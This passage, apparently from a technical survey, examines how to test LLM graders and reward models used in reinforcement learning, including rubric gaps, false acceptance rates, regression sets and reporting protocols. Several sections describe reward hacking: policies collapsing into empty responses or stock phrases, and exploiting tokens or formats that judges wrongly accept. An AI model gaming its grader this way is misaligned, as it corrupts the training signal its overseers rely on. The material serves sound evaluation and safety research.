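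*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing pipelines either treat judges' outputs as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb. Its method includes the judges' error rates in the calculation. A builder needs some expert labels to estimate those rates, and should draw them partly from criteria on which the panel was unanimous, since errors shared by all the judges would appear there. Panels are therefore most useful for extending a small set of expert labels rather than replacing it.

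### A wrong dose that meets every criterion

All these methods label criteria that somebody has already written. A response can satisfy every one of them and still be dangerous.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a fever in a child who weighs 16 kg. The policy recommends paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram, a common dose for children, but states the total as 420 mg instead of 240 mg. It also advises fluids and explains when to see a doctor. The rubric has three criteria: recommends paracetamol (weight 5), says when to seek medical help (weight 3) and advises fluids (weight 2). A physician and the grader both mark all three as met. The response therefore earns the full reward despite the wrong dose, even though the grader applied the rubric correctly.

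The result changes if the rubric has a fourth criterion, "States a single dose of 240 mg", with a weight of 5.

| Does the rubric cover the dose? | Grader's verdict on the dose | Reward | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1.0 | The rubric |
| Yes | Met | 1.0 | The grader |
| Yes | Not met | 0.67 | Nothing |

In the first two rows, the policy gets the same reward for a dangerous answer, but a better grader would fix only the second case. Some of the loss that Mahmoud and colleagues saw was of the first kind, because strong graders preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

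A general criterion, such as "Contains no incorrect medical advice", can cover such gaps, including the wrong dose, but the grader then has to know the right dose and do the multiplication itself. The results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that the grader will often fail when it could not have answered the parent's question itself. A criterion that states the correct dose avoids this problem, but someone has to anticipate the error and write such a criterion for every question.

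A written criterion can also be wrong. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench's original rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid instructions. Of two others in the same rubric, one awarded seven points for stopping a medication and the other deducted ten for it. Translation introduced more errors. In a case about chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses written for Japanese users met that criterion. A grader that rejected all 54 would have applied it correctly, but 48 of them met the revised criterion after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119.

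To separate these failures, an expert can read each sampled response and list its serious flaws before seeing the rubric. The expert then judges the criteria and notes which one, if any, covers each flaw. A flaw that no criterion covers is a gap in the rubric, and one that the grader misses despite a suitable criterion is a grader error. The expert should also read some responses that earned full marks, because a test that collects only unmet criteria would never include the wrong dose.

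## How long a set of mistakes stays valid as the policy changes

A policy's responses change with every training update, while a test set stays fixed. Some researchers see this as a reason to keep a set unchanged. A fixed public set is free to reuse, and everyone tests on the same items, so results from different years and laboratories are comparable. We can compare GPT-4o's 57% on JudgeBench with Claude Opus 5.5's 95% only because the 350 pairs stayed the same. Users also report wrong labels over the years, so an old set can have fewer of them than a new one.

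The opposing view is that during training, the only mistakes a grader sees are those its policy currently makes, so its score on another model's old mistakes may be a poor guide to how well it catches them. Gupta and Joshi lean this way, warning that tests on fixed responses may understate how often a policy will produce mistakes that its grader accepts. They cite a process reward model, a grader that scores each step, which lost accuracy as training went on. They call the problem a hypothesis for graders that see a reference answer.

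Who is right depends on how fast a policy's mistakes change and whether the new ones are harder to catch.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

The largest comparison of generators comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 models grade their own and one another's responses, giving 225 pairings of generator and grader. To keep question difficulty from distorting the comparison, they measured how well graders caught mistakes using only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

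In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FAR rose from 32% to 83%. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern in all three subjects, and it held when the researchers changed the grading prompt or used a larger grader. Most graders reliably accepted correct responses even from weak generators, and accepted them slightly more often from strong ones.

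Zhou and colleagues explain the result with what they call surface-level errors. A weak model often contradicts itself or gets simple arithmetic wrong, and a grader can notice this without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well throughout. To check this, they had a language model look only for contradictions and basic mathematical errors in wrong solutions. These errors were less common in wrong solutions from stronger generators.

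Faulty labels could exaggerate the effect, because a strong model's supposed mistakes are more likely to be correct answers that the checking program wrongly rejected, but they can't explain all of it. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of real mistakes from both generators and every mislabelled correct answer, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct to produce a measured FAR of 83%. That is hard to believe, since the researchers used a second check to find correct answers that the program had rejected.

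A rising pass rate can hide this decline in a grader. Suppose a policy's pass rate rises from 30% to 80%, while the grader's FAR rises from 32% to 83% and its FRR stays at 5%. The share of accepted responses that are correct rises from 56% to 82%, but accepting every response would have given 30% and 80%. The grader's contribution has therefore shrunk from 26 percentage points to two, and its J has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12.

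These figures compare separate models, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B probably differ much more than a policy changes in one training run. Most of the graders were also no stronger than the best generators. A grader much stronger than the policy may keep working for longer, and one of equal strength can also do well. GPT-5 accepted only 10 of the 158 flawed responses in Hard2Verify, which came from GPT-5 itself and two other leading models of 2025. However, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a grader over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as generators became stronger, so a moderately better grader may not keep working for much longer.

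### From 78.3 to 37.3

Defenders of fresh sets can also cite graders that scored much lower on a newer benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, whose solutions came from open models of 2024. Pandit and colleagues report that it scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, which contains proofs by leading models of 2025. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5.

On both benchmarks, this score is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it is low whenever either rate is low. The first rate is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the exact first wrong step, and the second is the share of sound solutions in which it finds no error. Llama's results on Hard2Verify imply that it cleared 41 of the 42 sound responses but located the first error in only two of the 158 flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues found this typical of weak graders, which called almost every step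 correct.

Not all of the drop can be attributed to stronger generators, because the questions also became harder and the share that were open-ended, such as proofs, rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. The change in format matters especially for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Pandit and colleagues note that process reward models like this one estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer, and a proof often has no such answer. The problems in Hard2Verify are also recent, so graders are less likely to have seen their solutions in training.

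Comparing generators within Hard2Verify removes most of these differences, since all three models answered the same 80 problems in the same format. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as graders, and each caught wrong steps most easily in responses by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude was clearly the weakest generator, with four fully correct responses out of 72. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but the graders had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct responses. A builder therefore can't use a policy's benchmark score alone to estimate how well a grader will catch the policy's mistakes.

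### What changes during a single run

During training, unlike in a comparison of separate models, the policy adapts to one particular grader. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this adaptation in runs with rubric rewards. Each run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score answers to medical or science questions. Every 25 steps, they collected new responses to the same 300 prompts in each subject.

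They looked at criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three models on their panel rejected it, a stricter rule than the majority vote they had used to choose the graders:

share wrongly credited = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject and training grader | Share wrongly credited |
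|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to small policies. But all the policies came from one model family, and they ran each configuration only once.

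This share is not a FAR, and it could rise even if the grader got no worse. Suppose that between two early checkpoints the policy begins to meet 61 criteria and the grader wrongly credits another 39, making the share 39%. If the policy later begins to meet only 21 and the grader again wrongly credits 39, the share is 65%. The entire rise in medicine could come from the policy making fewer real improvements.

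Other results suggest that the weak grader did get worse. Its reward rose sharply on the fixed prompts, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose much less and then levelled off. That gap is unlikely to widen unless the grader credits a growing share of the criteria that the panel considers unmet. A test on the untrained policy's responses would have overstated how accurate this grader was later in the run. The same test would have remained a much better guide to the strong grader's accuracy, since that grader's reward stayed close to the panel's throughout.

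The panel's accuracy is less certain late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with human experts on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not on the policy's responses, which became 4.1 times as long in the medical run with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong grader's new credits, but some of these may have been deserved, because the strong grader did about as well as the panel's members in the comparison with experts.

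The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause and found that the proportions barely changed during training, which supports keeping a fixed set. The grader accepted part of a criterion as the whole in 36% of cases, credited something the response only implied in 35%, and matched the response to the criterion too loosely in 29%. The proportions were also nearly the same for both graders. If the causes stay the same and only their frequency changes, an old set still covers the right weaknesses, and a builder needs new responses mainly to measure how often each one occurs. But the model that described the causes was told to leave out all subject matter, so new medical or scientific errors could have appeared without changing the proportions.

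Sometimes a policy learns an entirely new kind of wrong answer that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. In another, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". An untrained policy would hardly ever submit either as an answer, so a set of mistakes collected before training would not have revealed the weakness. Adding a few such responses by hand takes minutes but covers only known tricks.

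Leaky unit tests are a counterexample, since the share of buggy programs they rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. Buggy programs could easily pass those tests by accident, but the policy apparently did not learn to exploit them. How quickly a set of mistakes becomes outdated therefore depends on the grader as well as the policy, so a builder has to measure it in each project.

### Running out of mistakes

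Fresh mistakes become harder to find as the policy improves. At a pass rate of p, it takes an average of

1 / (1 − p)

responses to get one mistake. The last column of the table assumes that a matching program rejects 1% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones.

| Pass rate | Responses per mistake | Responses for 300 mistakes | Share of supposed mistakes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 600 | 1% |
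| 90% | 10 | 3,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 30,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 300,000 | 91% |

At a pass rate of 99%, generating 30,000 short answers may be affordable, but someone also has to check about 600 supposed mistakes to find the 300 real ones.

Benchmarks on which the best models score near 100% yield few labelled mistakes by those models. Pandit and colleagues mention that GPT-5 Pro scored at least 96.5% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. If it scored exactly 96.5%, 64 attempts at each problem would give 1,920 responses and about 67 mistakes. Most of the mistakes would probably come from the few hardest problems. If all 67 came from five problems, and errors were as strongly correlated as Xin found for matching programs, they would provide less information than ten independent mistakes.

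The builder can get more mistakes by using a weaker generator or harder questions. Harder questions are better for estimating a FAR, because in Zhou and colleagues' tests difficulty had no clear effect on how well graders caught mistakes. Mistakes from an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model would probably make the grader look more accurate than it is. The harder questions should keep the format the grader will see in training, since a change from short answers to proofs could itself affect the grader's accuracy.

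The training run is another source of mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write 16 responses to each prompt in every update, and a builder can save a random sample of such responses without generating any more. Questions that the policy always gets right supply no mistakes, but this does little harm because the policy also learns nothing from them in GRPO. For tasks without an answer key, the main constraint is labeling. Hard2Verify required two and a half hours of expert time per response, so labeling 300 new responses at that rate would take 750 hours.

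### Refreshing the set without losing the comparison

A test set can combine a fixed group of mistakes with new ones from recent checkpoints of the policy. The builder can use the fixed group to check whether the grader has changed, and the new ones to check whether the policy's mistakes have changed.

Suppose the anchor consists of the untrained policy's mistakes, and the builder replaces the grader during training. At step 400, the builder runs the old and new graders on both parts.

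| Source of the mistakes | Accepted by the old grader | Accepted by the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, from the untrained policy | 6% | 3% |
| Fresh part, from the policy at step 400 | 14% | 8% |

The new grader accepts about half as many mistakes as the old one from either source, but the policy's mistakes have become harder for both graders to catch. A builder who recorded only the current grader's FAR on the current policy would see it rise from 6% to 8% and might conclude that replacing the grader was a bad idea. The anchor is also useful when nobody has deliberately changed anything, because a company that hosts a model may update it without notice.

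Checkpoints should be close enough together to catch a problem before it becomes widespread. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies that collapsed into empty responses did so within about 170 steps. In another study they cite, researchers built eight biases into judges, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Sampling every 200 steps could miss the start of either problem, while sampling every 25 or 50 steps would usually catch it. Saving responses is easy, and a builder does not have to label them all right away. Experts can read more of those from the period when something seems to have changed.

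Mahmoud and colleagues offer one signal of such a change that needs no labels and no second grader. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In both runs with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking around the middle of training, within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked, while the weak grader's own reward kept rising almost to the end. A builder could collect and label an extra sample whenever the difference stops shrinking.

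The size of each sample limits how small a rise in FAR the builder can detect. About 15 mistakes from each of two generators would usually reveal a rise as large as the one from 32% to 83%. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% with 80% probability takes about 550 independent mistakes from each checkpoint. Most teams can't label that many every 50 steps, so they may have to combine mistakes from several neighbouring checkpoints and notice a slow rise in FAR late.

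Replacing only some of the fresh items each time, perhaps a third, keeps some overlap between consecutive versions. The new items should include newly written questions, because a grader may have seen the old ones and their answers in training. A grader that has memorized an answer can reject a wrong response without examining it. One sign of this is that its score rises on an old public set but not on a private anchor of similar difficulty. The anchor therefore has to stay private, while the public set is still used for comparisons with other laboratories.

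Version numbers should cover more than the questions, because scores also depend on the policy checkpoint, sampling temperature, labels, rubric, grader's prompt and settings, and the program that extracts the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of correct answers written in different forms. Correcting a label creates a new version of the set, and earlier graders have to run on it again before anyone compares their scores. In Mahmud's hardware benchmark, removing six bad pairs cut the average FAR almost in half.

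### Keeping repairs out of the test

Mistakes that fool a grader are the best material for improving it, but once a builder uses them this way, they no longer show how the grader will do on mistakes it has not encountered. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted responses containing certain meaningless tokens. After researchers trained it to reject the tokens they had found, the average number of false acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other tokens, which judges retrained this way still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Testing only the original tokens would have overstated how well the retraining worked.

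A new mistake should therefore start in the test and leave it permanently once someone uses it to rewrite a prompt, add a rule or train the grader. All other responses to the same question, and any close copies of that question, should be removed with it. Otherwise, a grader that has learned the answer from one response could use it to judge the rest.

The items that leave are still useful as a regression set, a collection of past cases that programmers rerun after every change to check that nothing broke. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) builds a reference-based grader around such a set. The grader combines small pieces of code, each handling one form of answer, with a language model, GPT-5.4-Mini. Each piece of code can accept a response, reject it or abstain, and the language model judges the responses on which every piece abstains.

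The regression set has 5,000 labelled examples. When the grader repeatedly makes the same kind of error on them, another model proposes a new piece of code or a repair to an existing one. The proposal has to pass four checks. It must give the right verdict on the examples it was written for, and be right or abstain on similar-looking counterexamples. It must handle cases that the existing code does not. Finally, the system replays all 5,000 examples and rejects the change if the code makes any new error.

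One repair concerned a question about corn genetics. The reference answer was AaCCRr and the response was AaCCrr, which differ only in whether one letter is capitalized. Many matching programs ignore capitalization to allow for careless typing, and would treat the two as the same. The new rule keeps capitals in identifiers of this kind and rejects the response. The replay then confirmed that the rule had not caused errors elsewhere.

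To see how much the checks mattered, Zhao and colleagues went back to 200 proposed changes and removed one check at a time.

| Checks applied | Changes accepted | Errors found in replay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0 |
| All except the full replay | 51 | 17 |
| Only the examples the change was written for | 95 | 36 |

Checking only that a repair fixes the error that prompted it is not enough, as the last row shows. Nearly half of the 200 changes passed that test, but together they would have introduced at least 36 new errors. The true number may be higher because some of these changes had no saved replay.

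The system rejected every change that would have caused an error on the 5,000 examples, so the absence of errors there isn't evidence of the code's accuracy elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore froze the grader and tested it on four public benchmarks with 8,295 examples. They had already checked the regression set for overlap and found no exact copies of the benchmark questions, though 84 question-and-reference-answer pairs were similar. The code made 2,665 decisions on the benchmarks, and all agreed with the labels. The grader's average accuracy was 93.05%, compared with 91.29% for the language model alone with the same prompt.

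If a rule allows no new errors, one wrong label can block a good change. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which the finished grader still disagreed with a benchmark's label. Only 27 were clear grader errors, while the other 53 involved ambiguous questions or doubtful labels. A builder should check such disagreements before adding them to a regression set.

The rule is also too strict for most changes to a language-model grader, because a new prompt usually corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the official prompts of four benchmarks with their own, average accuracy rose by 0.26 points, but accuracy on one benchmark fell by 0.1. For such changes, a builder can limit new false acceptances instead of forbidding them, and have someone read each one before deciding whether to adopt the change. The regression set also has to grow, or it will catch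 only errors on the kinds of answers that earlier policies gave. Zhao and colleagues recommend numbered versions of the rules and continuous replay as new subjects and forms of answer appear.

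## Whether a grader's score on the set predicts what training does

Builders test graders to find out which one will train the best policy. They can check whether the test scores predict this by training the same policy with several graders and comparing the results with the scores. The two main comparisons have conflicting results and cover only nine and 17 reward models, because each grader needs its own training run.

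### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran an experiment to validate PPE, and its results were more encouraging. They took 8,000 prompts, most of them from real users, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each 16 times. Nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 responses. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring response to every prompt with another from its ranking. They trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. They then put the nine trained models and three untrained ones on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

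| Reward model | Mean accuracy on PPE's five benchmarks | Accuracy on mathematics | Arena rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
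| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

The untrained Llama had a rating of 1178, and each rating has a margin of error of about ten points, so the last four reward models brought no detectable improvement.

Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the ratings. Among the correctness measures, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the ratings best, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. For the scores in the table, the correlation with the ratings is 0.60 for mean accuracy and 0.75 for mathematics. Accuracy at predicting human votes predicted the ratings better than the correctness measures did, which is unsurprising because the ratings also come from human votes.

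Nine reward models are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.60 runs from about −0.10 to 0.90. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation falls to 0.33 for mean accuracy but is still 0.61 for mathematics.

Frick and colleagues split the human votes by category and found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. Test builders should therefore look at a grader's lowest score across subjects as well as its mean.

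DPO also makes the prediction easier. The untrained model generated all the responses before training, so the policy could not try new ones and learn which the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms which sample from the policy during training may need a reward model with different qualities.

Wang and colleagues did sample from the policy, and they also saw test scores and training results rise together. The reward model's benchmark average rose slightly when they kept updating it on the policy's latest responses. The policy trained with the updated reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a chatbot benchmark, up from 30.2%. But the updates also adapted the reward model to this policy, which may have helped more than the small gain in general accuracy.

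### Judges at 81% and 92%

The nearest thing to a minimum score that a grader must reach comes from *VerifyBench*, by Yan and colleagues, which tests graders that see a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, these accuracies correspond to a J of 0.62 and 0.84.

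Such thresholds apply only to the set they were found on. Yan and colleagues built a harder set from responses on which five strong models split three to two. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b both score 96% on the ordinary set, but 72% and 88% on the hard one. A builder who applied the 92% rule to the hard set would reject both.

The rule also fails for some graders on the ordinary set. Math-Verify, a popular matching program, scores only 67% there, well below the level at which judges did harm. Yet using it as the reward works almost as well as using a much more accurate replacement.

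Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained that replacement, a family of language models that compare a response's final answer with the reference. They collected responses by 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks, and people labelled every item in the test sets. All versions of xVerify exceeded 95% accuracy on these sets. Three versions scored between 82.5% and 92% on Yan and colleagues' ordinary set, where Math-Verify scored 67%. But Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify.

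The kind of error Math-Verify makes probably explains much of this. Matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, and Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the form Math-Verify expects. Once a policy does this, the two graders give it much the same rewards. Chen and colleagues' test set would exaggerate the difference between graders because they deliberately added answers in many forms, by renumbering options, rewriting formulas and rephrasing the final sentence. Accepting many forms is more useful when a program grades many different models than when it grades a single policy, which can learn the required format.

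### Seventeen runs with PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for the doubtful view. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on six subjects, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response among four, so random guessing would score 25%. Some of the bad responses are natural mistakes, while others come from models told to make errors or stray from the question.

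Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones were right so often that the choice of response mattered little.

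They then trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO in which the model being trained writes new responses throughout training. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks.

| Reward models used for training | RewardBench 2 score | PPE correctness score | Policy's average after PPO |
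|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent to strong ones, built on Tulu | 49.8 to 68.7 | 57.5 to 61.6 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones, built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 40.0 to 54.5 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 59.3 to 59.5 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 63.7 to 64.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but its scores did not predict which of the nine in the first row would produce better policies. Those scores span 19 points, while the resulting policies' scores span only 1.2. The correlation between the two is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. This may be partly because Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint. If a policy improved and then got worse by exploiting its reward model, the best checkpoint would come from before the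 decline.

The last row is more worrying for anyone who picks the top grader from a ranking. The three reward models with the highest scores on both benchmarks improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while each of the nine in the first row improved it by at least 5.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because the three reward models came from a different line of models than the policy. They advise builders to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly. All the mismatched reward models in this row share one base model, so it is uncertain how widely the advice applies.

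Testing on the policy's own responses would not have revealed the problem either. The best-of-16 test used responses from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and the three Llama-based reward models picked better responses than the other 14 reward models did. But they were bad at guiding Tulu to new responses during PPO.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi argue that many conflicting results make sense once researchers distinguish between kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The average reward for a response is then

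average reward = FAR + J × (1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is not)

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the FAR and leaves a signal proportional to J. Suppose a grader has an FAR of 20% and an FRR of 10%. Correct responses earn 0.9 on average and mistakes 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of the 1.0 that a perfect grader would give. The policy still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed further.)

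Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. With a fixed training budget, slower learning also means a worse final policy.

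According to this theory, a judge with a J of 0.62 should slow learning without making the policy worse. Judges with 81% accuracy did make it worse, which suggests that their errors were not random.

The dangerous errors are false acceptances that depend on a feature the policy can learn to produce, such as a phrase or a format. Suppose two graders accept every correct response and 5% of a policy's mistakes. The first accepts mistakes at random, while the second accepts exactly those that contain a certain phrase. Both have the same false acceptance rate (FAR) on a set of mined mistakes, even though the policy can learn to exploit only the second grader's errors.

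With the first grader, correct responses always get a higher average reward than any kind of mistake, so with enough training the policy can approach 100% correct. The second grader gives mistakes that contain the phrase the same reward as correct responses. Correct responses make up 10% of the total and these mistakes make up 4.5%. If both become more common at the same rate until nothing else is left, the policy levels off at 69% correct, with a perfect training reward and a grader FAR of 100%. If the phrase is easier to learn than the mathematics, the mistakes increase faster and the policy may stop solving problems altogether.

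Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers made a grader for arithmetic problems accept any response with a chosen feature. The policy's accuracy was 85.6% after training with a correct grader, but 0.6% when the grader accepted one feature and 64.3% when it accepted another. The policy did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature brought and how often the policy already produced it. A low FAR at the start therefore does not protect against exploitation, although a policy is less likely to discover a feature it almost never produces.

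Other errors follow a pattern that the policy cannot use, such as the bugs missed by leaky unit tests. Wrong answer keys are another case. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered performance by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

Language-model graders probably make few random errors in this sense. The commercial models that Mahmud retested on hardware modules almost always repeated their verdicts, so most of their errors must depend on the module. Repeated verdicts don't show whether a policy could exploit those errors.

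The evidence for this account is still narrow. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test and did not carry over to other model families. A builder who compared graders by training this model could therefore conclude that a useless grader works.

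### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Average accuracy can also mislead because training increasingly favors the responses that a grader scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect for a policy that maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more change.

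Their formula can be used to compare two flawed graders. Suppose the true quality of the original policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One grader ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order, and the other reverses the better half. Neither makes any other errors, so each picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time.

| Grader | Average true quality at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
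|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Reverses the worse half | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Reverses the better half | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The two flawed graders look almost equally good at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 one is as good as a perfect grader and the other is hardly better than it was with light training. An accuracy score from randomly chosen pairs would not distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues refined medical rubrics by asking a model what distinguished two responses. A policy trained with rubrics based on very good responses won 26.5% of comparisons with a stronger model, while one trained with rubrics based on good responses won 22.4%. Using four varied pairs of very good responses raised the win rate to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its own preferences.

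The theory assumes that a grader's score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover bad responses that score well because of a stock phrase. It gives builders a reason to check the responses a grader scores highest, as PPE's best-of-k curves do.

### What mined mistakes can reveal

A builder can use a mined set to look for exploitable errors among those that are already common. Suppose a grader accepts 50 of 1,000 mistakes, an FAR of 5%. Forty of the 1,000 mistakes share an unusual format, and the grader accepts 36 of those. The FAR is 90% for mistakes in this format and 1.5% for the rest. The policy already produces the format in 4% of its mistakes and would nearly always be rewarded for it, so this grader is much riskier than one whose 50 false acceptances have nothing in common.

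A mined set cannot include an error that the policy has not yet made, and will probably miss a rare one. If one mistake in 10,000 has a feature that fools the grader, a set of 300 mistakes has a 3% chance of including an example. A training run that samples 500,000 responses, half of them wrong, would produce about 25 examples even if the feature never became more common, and each example that earns a reward makes further ones more likely.

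A larger set helps only a little, since it would need about 30,000 mistakes to have a 95% chance of including one example. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend adversarial probes for language-model graders, in which testers search for wrong responses that the grader accepts. These probes can find errors that random sampling would miss, but they don't show whether the policy would find them too.

### Measuring the grader at both ends of training

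In their reporting protocol, Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to test the grader on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and to publish either both error rates or J with a confidence interval. They say nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed responses understate the false acceptances a policy can exploit. If researchers routinely reported the grader's scores from both the start and end of training, others could check which starting scores predict a good result.

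FAR and FRR should be reported separately. Suppose a grader's FAR rises from 5% to 40% during training while its FRR falls from 10% to 2%. Its J falls from 0.85 to 0.58, which shows only that the grader got worse. The separate rates suggest that the policy learned both to use the format the grader expects and to make mistakes the grader accepts.

FAR can rise because the policy has exploited the grader or because a stronger policy makes subtler mistakes. To tell which, one can run an unrelated grader with a similar starting FAR on the same two sets of responses. If its FAR rises just as much, the mistakes have probably become harder to spot in general. If only the training grader's FAR rises, the policy has probably adapted to that grader.

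The protocol also includes an independent measure of correctness alongside the training reward, results for both the final and the best checkpoint, and more than one run. Repeated runs matter because whether a policy finds exploitable errors depends partly on chance. If half of all runs collapse, as in the experiment with empty responses, the grader has a 50% chance of looking safe after one run and a 12.5% chance of looking safe because none of three runs collapses.
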